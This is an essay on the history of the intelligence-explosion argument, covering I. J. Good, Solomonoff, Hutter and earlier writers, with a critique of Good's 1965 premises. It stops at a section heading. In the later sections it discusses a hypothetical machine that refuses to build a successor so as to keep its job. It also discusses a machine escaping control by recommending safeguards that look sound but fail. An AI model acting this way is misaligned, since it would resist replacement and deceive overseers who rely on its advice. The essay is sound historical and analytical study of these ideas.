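# The intelligence explosion as an idea: I. J. Good, Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter

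## The idea and its three authors

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, driven by machines that design better machines. The argument for expecting one is that designing machines is a kind of intellectual work, so a machine that does every kind of intellectual work better than any person also designs better machines than any person can. The machines it designs can then design better ones still. If this continues, human intelligence falls far behind, and people will have had to build only the first of these machines.

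The British statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in the 1960s, and he called the machine that sets it off an ultraintelligent machine. Later writers often speak of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to an AI makes it better at producing the next one. Many of them also have the process start earlier, at human-level AI, meaning a machine about as capable as a person at intellectual work in general. Good's starting point is more demanding, since his machine is already far more capable than any person.

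Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is mostly about how brains might store meaning, but it includes a verbal argument for an intelligence explosion, a few sentences long. Two other researchers, both better known for mathematical theories of learning and prediction, later took up the idea. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the American Ray Solomonoff, presents a growth model with equations whose solution becomes infinite at a finite date. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the German computer scientist Marcus Hutter, analyzes what it could mean for intelligence, as distinct from computing speed, to explode.

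### The authors

Irving John Good (1916–2009), known to his colleagues as Jack, took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and joined Bletchley Park, the British wartime code-breaking centre, in May 1941. In his Virginia Tech CV (2004), he described himself as main statistician there under Alan Turing, the founder of the theory of computation, and then under Turing's colleagues Hugh Alexander and Max Newman. By his own account, he also produced more than half of the theory for using Colossus, a code-breaking machine and one of the first electronic computers. He recalled that he and Turing were already discussing "the possibility of machine intelligence and automatic chess", according to MacTutor's *Irving John Good*, a biography from the University of St Andrews. After the war he worked on the early computer at Manchester, spent eleven years at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency,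 and consulted for IBM for a few weeks, where his work included evaluating the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He moved permanently to Virginia in 1967.

Good's reputation rested on statistics. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) counts him among the founders of modern Bayesian inference, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. His code-breaking added little to his reputation at the time because it remained secret until 1974, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. A reader of his paper in 1965 might have known of his work in statistics but was unlikely to know of his work at Bletchley.

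Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) studied physics at the University of Chicago, where the philosopher Rudolf Carnap taught him probability. His widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026), recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that in his junior year he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, then the usual name for the study of thinking machines, and that nobody responded. In 1956 he was one of about ten people at the Dartmouth summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, and he stayed the whole summer. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, regard his 1960 work, now called algorithmic probability, as his great contribution. It gives the probability of a sequence of symbols when nothing is known about where the sequence came from. That probability is the chance that a general-purpose computer, given a program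 made of random coin flips, will produce output that begins with the sequence. A particular program of 10 binary digits comes up about once in a thousand tries and one of 20 digits about once in a million, so sequences with a short description get most of the probability. The same rule can be used to predict how a given sequence will continue. No computer can work out the exact values, though a program can approach them from below.

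The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov independently reached a closely related idea a few years later, and the notion of complexity that both men used is named after Kolmogorov. According to Gács and Vitányi, Solomonoff's publications drew little notice until Kolmogorov began to refer to them in 1968. Solomonoff spent most of his career outside universities. From 1970 he worked through his one-man company, Oxbridge Research, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which is the affiliation given on his 1985 essay.

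Marcus Hutter, born in Munich in 1967, trained as a physicist. His 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined Solomonoff's algorithmic probability, a method of prediction, with decision theory, a method of choosing actions given the probabilities of their outcomes. The result, AIXI, is a mathematical definition of an agent that chooses optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Like algorithmic probability, AIXI can't be run in full on any computer, and Hutter called it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). He has written two books on the theory, which he discusses in The Cartesian Cafe's *Marcus Hutter* (2024). He also offers a prize for compressing the text of Wikipedia, which requires finding short descriptions, a natural test of intelligence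 under Solomonoff's theory. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter. Hutter was a professor at the Australian National University when he wrote about the intelligence explosion, and he moved to DeepMind in 2019, according to his *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*.

### The dates

The three texts span 47 years, from 1965 to 2012, if Good's paper is dated to 1965. It fills pages 31 to 88 of the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, a series of survey books. The computer-science catalogue dblp dates the volume to 1965 (*Advances in Computers, Volume 6*, 1965), but the publisher's page gives 1 January 1966 (*Advances in Computers*, 1966), which looks more like a database entry than an actual publication date. A later reprint from Virginia Tech carries a 1965 copyright date. Hutter also cites the paper under 1965, and there is no strong reason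 to prefer 1966.

The content of Good's paper is older than either date. In a footnote, which flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces, Good traced the paper to two talks, one in October 1962 at a Los Angeles conference on "biocommunications" and the other in January 1963 at the winter meetings of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' society. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. The paper lists his affiliations as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, where he took up posts in 1964, but his CV places him in 1963 at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, and the footnote thanks a typist there. His argument is therefore best judged against what he could have known about computers in 1963. The difference of two or three years matters for priority, because other people were having similar thoughts in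 the same period.

Solomonoff's five-page essay appeared in the journal *Human Systems Management* in June 1985. Its four references cover machine discovery, the mind as a society of small problem solvers, and Solomonoff's own methods of training machines. The essay does not cite Good's paper. Solomonoff may still have read it, and the two men moved in overlapping circles, but the essay contains no evidence that he meant his model to extend Good's argument.

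There is no such doubt about Hutter, who named Good and Solomonoff among the mathematicians who had thought about the matter decades before him. He presented his article of February 2012 as an addition to one that the philosopher David Chalmers had published in 2010. By then a public debate was well under way. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had written two popular books on the subject. Hutter mentions annual conferences on it that drew nearly a thousand people. His paper is early only compared with what has followed. Good and Solomonoff both died in 2009, before Chalmers's and Hutter's articles were published.

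### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The word "explosion" can refer to two kinds of growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. It grows hyperbolically when the percentage rises with the size of the quantity. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

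Two quantities both start at 1 and initially grow at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The first always grows at that rate. The second grows at 10 per cent multiplied by its own size, so its growth rate is 20 per cent a year when it reaches 2 and 50 per cent when it reaches 5. The first follows $dx/dt = 0.1x$, with the solution $x = e^{0.1t}$, and the second follows $dx/dt = 0.1x^2$, with the solution $x = 1/(1 - 0.1t)$.

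| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The exponential quantity doubles every 6.9 years and is finite at every date. The hyperbolic one takes five years to double the first time, two and a half the second and a year and a quarter the third, and infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. With noisy data, an observer would have trouble telling the two apart for most of that time. After five years, the exponential quantity has grown to 1.65 times its starting value and the hyperbolic one to 2 times.

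In the strict sense, a singularity is an infinite change in finite time. People also use the word loosely for any change too fast for them to follow. No physical quantity is likely to become infinite, so a formula that reaches infinity on a given date must stop describing the world before then, and how long before cannot be worked out from the formula alone. An intelligence explosion does not require a singularity in the strict sense, or even hyperbolic growth, because a steep enough exponential would also leave people far behind. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a constant 50 per cent a year stays ahead of the hyperbolic one in the table until the last four weeks of the ten years.

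The best-known exponential in computing is Moore's law, named after the engineer Gordon Moore. It is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, and so, roughly, does the computing power that a given sum buys. Hutter took the interval to be a year and a half. Solomonoff, who did not use the name, had assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years.

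People did the research behind those doublings, and faster chips gave them better tools but did not make them cleverer. If machines take over the research, they will be improving themselves, and the growth rate of their ability may rise as their ability rises, as in the right-hand column of the table. But improvements can also become harder to find as a field advances. If the difficulty grows in step with the researchers' ability, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential again. If it grows faster, the percentage growth rate falls. For example, a quantity that starts at the same 10 per cent a year, but whose percentage rate halves each time its size doubles, takes about ten years to double once if the rate falls smoothly.

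## Statements of the idea before 1965

The argument for an intelligence explosion combines four ideas with different histories: machines may surpass people intellectually; machines may design other machines; a better machine may be a better designer, so that each design speeds up the next; and the result may be an explosion. The first is by far the oldest, and it doesn't depend on the others, since people could do all the designing until a machine surpassed them. The feedback from a machine's ability to the speed of the next improvement distinguishes the explosion argument, but most of the early texts leave it out.

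### Machines that breed

In 1847 Richard Thornton, editor of a religious periodical called the *Primitive Expounder*, wrote about a newly invented mechanical calculator. He expected it to harm pupils by sparing them mental effort. He then wondered whether such machines, once perfected, might think of a way to remedy all their own defects and then produce ideas beyond human understanding. He raised this in a single rhetorical question and may have meant it as a joke. Still, his machine first improves itself and then surpasses people, which is closer to Good's argument than much of what came later.

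The English writer Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863, a Christchurch newspaper published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. As Taylor and Dorin (2020) recount in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Butler observed that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He expected the machines to treat people kindly for as long as they needed people to feed and repair them. He proposed destroying every machine, if it was not already too late.

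Butler also noted that machinery was already making machinery, though a lathe that cuts the parts of another lathe does not help design it. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he wrote that there "seem no limits to the results of accumulated improvements" if machines inherit them from generation to generation. Unlike in an intelligence explosion, though, these improvements come from people, who put labour and thought into making machines "breed better and better" because they believe it is in their interest. The pace therefore depends on human ingenuity, and cleverer machines do not raise it.

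A few years after Butler's letter, Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, described a learning machine in a paper for a Cambridge discussion society. Bands connect the machine's wheels, and a band tightens each time the two wheels it joins turn together, so the machine comes to associate one movement with the other. Marshall added that the machine might make others like itself, with small accidental differences, and that natural selection would favour the best of them. Machines would then improve through accident and selection, without a human designer. The paper was not published until 1994, so it can hardly have influenced anyone beyond its first small audience. In 1879 George Eliot published a dialogue in which machines that repair and reproduce themselves make even the most intellectual people redundant. Butler thought she had copied *Erewhon*, but Taylor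 and Dorin think it perfectly possible that she reached the idea on her own.

### Campbell's stories

In magazine fiction, machines took over the design of other machines. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata*, which *Weird Tales* published in 1929, machines learn to design their own offspring and humanity dies out, according to Taylor and Dorin's *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*. John W. Campbell, an influential writer and editor of American science fiction, went further in *The Last Evolution* (1932). When invaders from another solar system attack the Earth, the machines that live alongside people design a super-intelligent machine. That machine starts further rounds of design, each with a more sophisticated result. The final one contains no metal or crystal and consists "of pure, living force", in the text reprinted in HiLobrow's *The Last Evolution* (2020). It repels the invaders,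 but too late to save humanity. One of the last two people takes comfort in how quickly the machines advance, since flesh needs thousands of years to advance a step, while the machines' kind of body "overnight leaps ahead to new heights".

So something very like the whole sequence was in print 26 years before Good spoke of an explosion. But Campbell gave no reason to expect it outside the story. His machines redesign themselves to win a war, and a reader could enjoy that without concluding anything about real machines of that kind, of which there were practically none in 1932. In *The Machine* (1935), which he wrote as Don A. Stuart, a people on another planet set a thinking machine the task of making better versions of itself, much the same task Good would later give his own machine. Campbell was more interested in what came afterwards. The machine meets all its makers' basic needs, they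 degenerate, and it leaves the planet so that they can learn to live without it.

### Von Neumann and Turing

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could make another machine at least as complicated as itself, when in ordinary experience a factory is more complicated than the things it produces. Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality* describes his solution. One unit of the machine builds whatever a coded tape describes, another copies the tape, and a control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes the machine itself, the machine builds a duplicate with its own copy of the tape. Offspring inherit chance changes to the tape, and some changes let them do harder tasks than their parents.

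Von Neumann lectured on machines that make other machines at the University of Illinois in December 1949, in words close to Good's. Below a "critical size", he said, the process degenerates and machines make only simpler machines. Above it, the process "can become explosive", and each automaton can produce others "of higher potentialities than itself". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, judges that von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

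The resemblance is partly one of vocabulary. Von Neumann's machines improve by mutation, and being more capable does not make a machine better at producing useful mutations. His explosion is like a chain reaction, in which each generation leads to more than the last but the process itself does not improve. In 1952, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch supplied some of what was missing. *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion* quotes his remark that such a machine, being capable of learning, "could make other machines better adapted to its environment". This improvement comes from what the parent has learned, though McCulloch did not go on to ask whether the offspring would make better machines faster.

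Good probably did not take the idea of an intelligence explosion from von Neumann's Illinois lecture, which was not published until 1966, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. But he could have read an earlier lecture, given in 1948 and published in 1951, in which von Neumann said that sufficiently complicated automata could construct "higher entities".

Von Neumann's name is more often attached to the word "singularity", but the evidence is thin. It comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), a memoir by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his friend of 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam was paraphrasing from memory. He gave no date for the conversation, left it unclear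 which of them chose the word, and did not mention intelligent machines in that sentence or the ones around it. In his own 1955 essay for Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, von Neumann blamed the crisis of technology on a world that had become "undersized and underorganized" for it. That fits a worry about technology in general better than one about thinking machines.

Turing (1951) wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* as a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. He questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. He said that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. The machines would not die, he added, and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". They therefore improve one another quickly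 through conversation, but no machine in the passage designs another.

Turing may not have been entirely serious. Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* argues that he was mocking the alarmist newspaper stories of his day, that he signalled this by citing *Erewhon*, and that in 1951 he called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote". But even if machine thinking was a long way off, it could outstrip human powers soon after it started, and his remark about feeble powers concerns only that second step. His tone also matters little to the question of who stated the idea first, since a half-serious statement still counts and Butler's letter was hardly solemn either.

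### Good from 1951 to 1962

The earliest text to which Good later traced his argument is a book review, *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (Good, 1951). It discusses a short textbook on computers by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had called it an "exciting" question whether machines would ever think for themselves, in the sense of handling symbols unpredictably but usefully. Good replied that if future machines could do this, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, however inconveniently, because the difficulty was finding a suitable program. He added that a nearly human or superhuman machine could become "a modern oracle", and that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior "if the machine could do its own programming".

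This ties the human level to a machine's ability to program itself, which is a step towards the later argument, but it does not describe an explosion. Good did not say what a self-programming machine would do next or how fast, and he conceded that such speculations would have been out of place in Hartree's matter-of-fact book.

Good described the explosion in a lecture at an IBM laboratory at Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, which IBM printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of the paper is about the brain and the perceptron, and the argument comes only on the last page before the references. Good argued that once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design an even better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he wrote. Machines would take over all the problems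 of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good had another reason to expect an abrupt change, one that did not depend on machines designing machines. He thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size", a phrase von Neumann had used. If so, there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or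 divided by 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1988. The guess assumed that such a brain would be built within a century, which he considered more likely than not.

Elsewhere in the lecture, Good described the missing feedback. He defined learning as an organization using experience to modify its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modification is itself a procedure, which he called type II, and the organization can learn to improve that too, and so on up the hierarchy. A machine that did this would become better at improving itself. But Good used the hierarchy to speculate about the layers of the cerebral cortex, and he did not return to it when he discussed the explosion.

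Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1962 in the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*, describes the route to the explosion in more detail, starting from evolution. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and its ancestors were human for only about a million of those years, at most a tenth of one per cent of the time. If time is any guide to difficulty, nearly all the difficulty lies before the human stage, so Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard. He seems to have meant a capacity to learn rather than any existing skill, since he described the lizard as "totally unable to play draughts".

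Good thought a small lizard was handicapped by its small brain, so anyone who could build a machine with a lizard's intelligence could probably build one with a baby's latent intelligence, at many times the expense. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would then produce a machine equal to the baby Newton or better. People would educate this machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a larger and "far more economical" successor. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". Medicine and information retrieval would make great advances every month, and human scientists might have to accept a lesser role.

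The argument depends heavily on the step from lizard to baby, which assumes that the two differ mainly in size. Good knew of reasons to doubt this. He reported a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural networks with too few components could be very misleading about large ones. He also suggested that a brain above a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organize and become "mentally unbalanced", as businesses and countries can grow too large. That would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, but he preferred other explanations that would not limit a machine: a neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise, and a larger head would make a person top-heavy.

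In 1962, Good also considered that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it. To avoid this problem, he suggested that the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Later writers made this the standard picture, describing one system that rewrites itself rather than a line of successors.

In a note, Good defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Even a few decades of unprecedented progress followed by a plateau would satisfy this definition. The explosion he described was in science, caused by more intelligent machines, and he described only one round of redesign before it began.

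Good allowed that he might be wrong. Machines might have a ceiling, and people would then have to settle for ones that were "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval" and similar work. These machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would be uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of an intelligence explosion would then be specially bred men and women of genius. Good thought it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that no such ceiling existed, but he gave no argument for that estimate. An editor of the anthology added that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, now seems a poor choice, but the objection does not depend on it.

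### The question of priority

The table compares the main texts. For Good's lecture it gives the year of delivery.

| Text | Machines surpass people | Machines design machines | Each design speeds up the next | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton, 1847 | Yes | A machine corrects itself | No | No |
| Butler, 1863 and 1872 | Yes | Machines make machines, people improve them | No | No |
| Campbell, 1932 | Yes | Yes | Repeated rounds, no reason given | Yes, in fiction |
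| Von Neumann, 1949 | Not discussed | Through mutation | No | "Explosive" growth in complexity |
| Turing, 1951 | Yes, quickly | No | Machines sharpen one another's wits | No |
| Good, 1951 | Yes | A machine programs itself | No | No |
| Ulam, 1958 | No | No | Technology in general accelerates | "Singularity" in human history |
| Good, 1958 | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Good, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes, in science |

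In December 1958, Good forecast that machines would overtake people and design their own successors, and that these successors would follow one another quickly. None of these ideas was originally his, but he has a strong claim to have been the first to combine them in a forecast about real machines. Citing the 1965 paper for the argument dates it more than six years too late. That paper added the name "intelligence explosion" and replaced the lizard and the baby with a compact chain of reasoning.

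Good did not present the argument as new in 1965. He attached three numbered references to the sentence about the explosion, most probably the review, the IBM lecture and the 1962 essay. The essay had already credited the point to the review and the lecture. The credit is fair for the lecture but generous for the review, because the cited page describes a machine that writes its own programs but does not describe an explosion.

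It is harder to settle how much Good owed to Turing. The two had talked about machine intelligence during the war, and the 1951 review mentions that Turing had considered the problem of a program that thinks for itself. Max Newman, for whom both Good and Turing had worked at different times, was a regular on the panel of *The '51 Society*. Ideas could spread through such a small circle without anyone writing them down. But Turing did not say in his talk that a machine that outstrips people could design a better machine, and Good named only himself when he gave his sources for the explosion in 1962.

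## Good's 1965 argument, premise by premise

The best-known form of the argument takes up three sentences on the third page of a 58-page paper. Good put them at the start of a section on what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth, because he expected the first one to be very expensive. With one unstated step filled in, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
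2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine therefore far surpasses any person at designing machines.
4. It could therefore design machines better than itself.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

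Good left out step 3. In step 4 he wrote of "even better machines" without saying what they would be better than, but the argument requires them to be better than the machine that designs them. The six steps also don't show that anyone can build an ultraintelligent machine. Good addressed that separately in his conclusions, where he thought it more probable than not that one would be built within the twentieth century.

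### The first machine and its successor

By definition, an ultraintelligent machine outdoes everyone at every intellectual activity, so it also outdoes them at designing machines, whatever design consists of. This answers half of an objection in *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on the blog Conscious Entities. The post questions whether inventiveness is a single capacity. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after they had met earlier theories of evolution, studied tropical species and read Malthus. But even if invention takes several talents and a lot of reading, an ultraintelligent machine is better than people at all of it. The other half is harder to answer. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine, but nobody in his day had the metallurgy to make strong boilers. Making a boiler is not an intellectual activity, so the definition doesn't guarantee that anyone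 can build what the machine designs, or build it soon.

The definition is also stricter than the argument requires. A machine that designed other machines better than anyone but wrote poor poetry would not meet it, yet could still start the process Good described. The definition assumes part of the conclusion too, because if the first machine far surpasses everyone, human intelligence is far behind before the machine has redesigned anything. In his conclusions, Good gave the explosion as the reason the machine would be the last invention people needed to make. But a machine that invents better than anyone could make human inventors unnecessary without ever improving, as long as there were enough copies of it to do the work.

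The claim that the machine could design something better than itself has more support than Good spelled out. People would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and since it is a far better designer than they are, it ought to be able to improve on the design they gave it.

This assumes that the machine can outdo its designers. Good's definition compares it with any one person, but the designers would surely be a large team with years to spend, and a machine could outdo each of them individually without outdoing the team. Organizations already outdo individuals at many things. *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) discusses the economist Robin Hanson's argument that firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly. The comparison is imperfect, since a firm can't redesign its employees' brains. Good had also pointed out in 1962 that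 human committees have to communicate through "the slow medium of speech", while machines could exchange information fast enough to act as one.

There may also be nothing better to design. A perfect player of noughts and crosses, for example, can't lose, however clever its opponent. Good had allowed for a ceiling on machine intelligence in 1962, though he bet against it. He left that reservation out of the 1965 passage, but his introduction does give a reason to expect some room for improvement. He thought people would probably build the first machine in their own image, and that later machines would follow principles he did not try to guess. A machine modelled on the brain is unlikely to be the best one possible, so at least one better successor is plausible.

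The argument needs a further assumption to get from the first successor to a second. Suppose people design machine A, which then designs machine B. A's superiority over people is a reason to think it can improve on a human design. But A designed B, so B's superiority over people is no reason to think B can improve on that design. B has to be better than A at designing machines in particular, not just at mathematics or translation, and by enough to find improvements that A missed. Good took this for granted when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

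### From "better" to "explosion"

Even if every machine can design a better one, an explosion need not follow, because "better" could mean better by any amount, however small. The table compares two lines of machines, scored by their ability to design machines, with the first ultraintelligent machine at 1. In one line, every machine is 10 per cent better than its designer. In the other, the first gain is 10 per cent, and the percentage halves with each new machine.

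| Generation | Gain of 10% each time | Gain that halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.184 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.213 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.214 |

Every machine in both columns designs a better one, and the improvement never stops. With constant gains, ability passes 100 times the starting level in the 49th generation. With halving gains, the total rise never exceeds about 21 per cent, because the product $1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \dots$ approaches 1.214. Constant gains almost reach that level in two generations.

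Unlimited growth would not be enough for an intelligence explosion either. If the first generation gains 10 per cent, and later ones gain a half of that 10 per cent, then a third of it, then a quarter, and so on, ability eventually exceeds any given level. But it takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to increase tenfold.

Good also didn't say how long a round of design would take. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last and takes five years, ability doubles in 36 years, which is far slower than Moore's law. If each generation takes a month, ability triples in a year. A better designer might also work faster. If the first round takes a year and each machine works faster in proportion to its ability, the rounds take 1 year, then 0.91, then 0.83, and so on. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into eleven years, which would be a singularity in the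 strict sense. But if the gains halve each time, ability levels off, and faster work only makes it do so sooner.

Cost may also limit the process. If the first machine costs $100 million, as Good guessed in 1958, and each successor costs twice as much as the one before and is 10 per cent better, the tenth successor costs about $100 billion and is 2.6 times as good as the first machine. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a forum post, argues that if a gain in intelligence takes more computing and time than it is worth, a perfectly rational machine may do better to pursue its aims with the intelligence it already has. A machine that "could" design better ones, as Good wrote, might therefore have no reason to.

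None of this makes an explosion unlikely, but whether one would happen depends on quantities that Good didn't estimate. He therefore had no grounds for "unquestionably", an odd word in a paper otherwise full of phrases like "fairly probable". His argument can still hold if ability levels off, provided it does so at a high enough level. If the first gain were 100 per cent and each later percentage gain were half the previous one, ability would level off at nearly five times its starting point. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as fairly rapid progress to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. Progress that eventually levels off can meet both that definition and Good's own from 1962.

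Howard Campaigne raised one of the missing assumptions before Good's paper was in print. In *Time Is*, a September 1964 talk, he credited Good with the idea of the last invention and added that it requires learning to have no limit. He then asked why learning should be limited. That is a fair question, but learning without a limit could still be very slow, since the gains that take six billion generations to add up to a factor of ten have no limit either.

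Later writers tried to supply the quantities. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credited Good with the basic argument and repaired it by adding a premise about the size of each gain. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast it as a question about growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI could accelerate research enough to bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

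### Two objections that Good answered

Good dealt with two objections straight after the passage. One came from B. V. Bowden, the editor of *Faster Than Thought*, a collection of papers on digital computers. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. A speaker at the IEEE meetings where Good presented some of his material made a similar point. Neither objection was about the size of the gains.

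Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that if anyone could build one, a machine costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. Suppose the ordinary machine costs as much as raising and educating ten people. Then Bowden is right that nobody should buy it. The ultraintelligent machine costs as much as raising and educating twenty people, but it does intellectual work that none of them could do, so it may well be worth the money.

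Good accepted what Bowden had said about the machine Bowden described, but accused him of overlooking the next one. His reply depends on the doubling, for which he gave no argument. In 1962 he had thought a small percentage increase enough to get from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton. His 1965 claim allows for a larger increase, but that increase also has to achieve more, since an ultraintelligent machine must far surpass Newton. If the true figure were a thousand times the cost, Bowden's objection could hold for a long time.

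The doubling is also the closest Good came, in the passage and the text around it, to relating ability to cost. It concerns people spending more on a machine they designed themselves, not machines designing machines. If ability does rise that steeply with spending just above the human level, that is some evidence that early successors could be much better without costing much more, which would support the argument for an explosion.

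Bowden's objection is weaker still if we separate price from ability. In the notes of the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, "human-level" AI can mean a machine that does tasks as well as a person at any price, or one that does them as well for the price of hiring a person. Bowden's objection is a good reason not to use an expensive machine for everyday work. But an explosion could begin with a single very expensive machine if some government were willing to pay for it and the machine could design cheaper ones, as Good had proposed in 1962.

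The other objection came from a science-fiction story that Good did not name. In it, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered, much as he had in 1962, that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until it had changed "out of all recognition".

Good's reply works if the machine fears only being made redundant. It works less well if the machine cares what happens after it is gone. A machine that objects to a successor because its aims might differ would also have reason to object to changing itself beyond recognition, since that might change its own aims. Adding equipment is also more limited than starting again. Better parts can improve a steam locomotive, but at some point an electric one is the better design. Good's reply therefore keeps the process going but may slow it. He did not give the simpler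 answer that a docile machine would design its successor when people asked it to. A machine that refused would not be docile, and Good's claim about the last invention depends on docility.

### The words that quotations leave out

Many quotations of the passage stop before that condition. One online collection of quotations from Good puts a full stop after the clause about the last invention. Campaigne had also cited Good for the last invention without mentioning docility. James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book on the dangers of AI, that writers almost always omit both this condition and the first sentence of the paper. In that sentence, Good declared that the survival of man depends on "the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine.

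The condition limits the claim that people need make no further inventions. Without it, Good seems to promise that people can leave everything to the machine once it exists. The condition makes this depend on the machine remaining under control, which he did not take for granted. It doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, because a disobedient machine could also design better machines and leave people just as far behind.

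In 1958 Good had wanted people to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but in 1965 he wanted the machine to tell people how to control it. Barrat reasonably takes this to mean that Good did not expect people to work it out for themselves. But people can trust the machine's advice only if it is already docile. A machine trying to escape control could recommend safeguards that looked sound but didn't work, and people would have trouble noticing because the machine is, by definition, far better than they are at judging such things. The machine therefore has to be somewhat docile before people ask for its advice, and Good did not explain in the passage how they would make it so.

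Leaving out the opening sentence removes Good's reason for wanting the machine. The passage then reads as a detached prediction, or even a warning, when he was urging people to build it soon. Barrat attributes the urgency to problems such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, but near the passage Good mentioned only problems created by "microbes and men", which the machines might be able to solve. Good's former assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the explosion.

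The opening sentence and the condition also conflict. If human survival depends on building the machine early, there is less time to make sure it is docile. Good did not discuss this conflict, and a reader who has seen only the shortened passage cannot notice it.

Good himself is partly to blame for the shortened version. In the paper's conclusions, 45 pages after the passage, he repeated that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, but left out the condition.

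## How Good expected the machine to be built, valued and controlled

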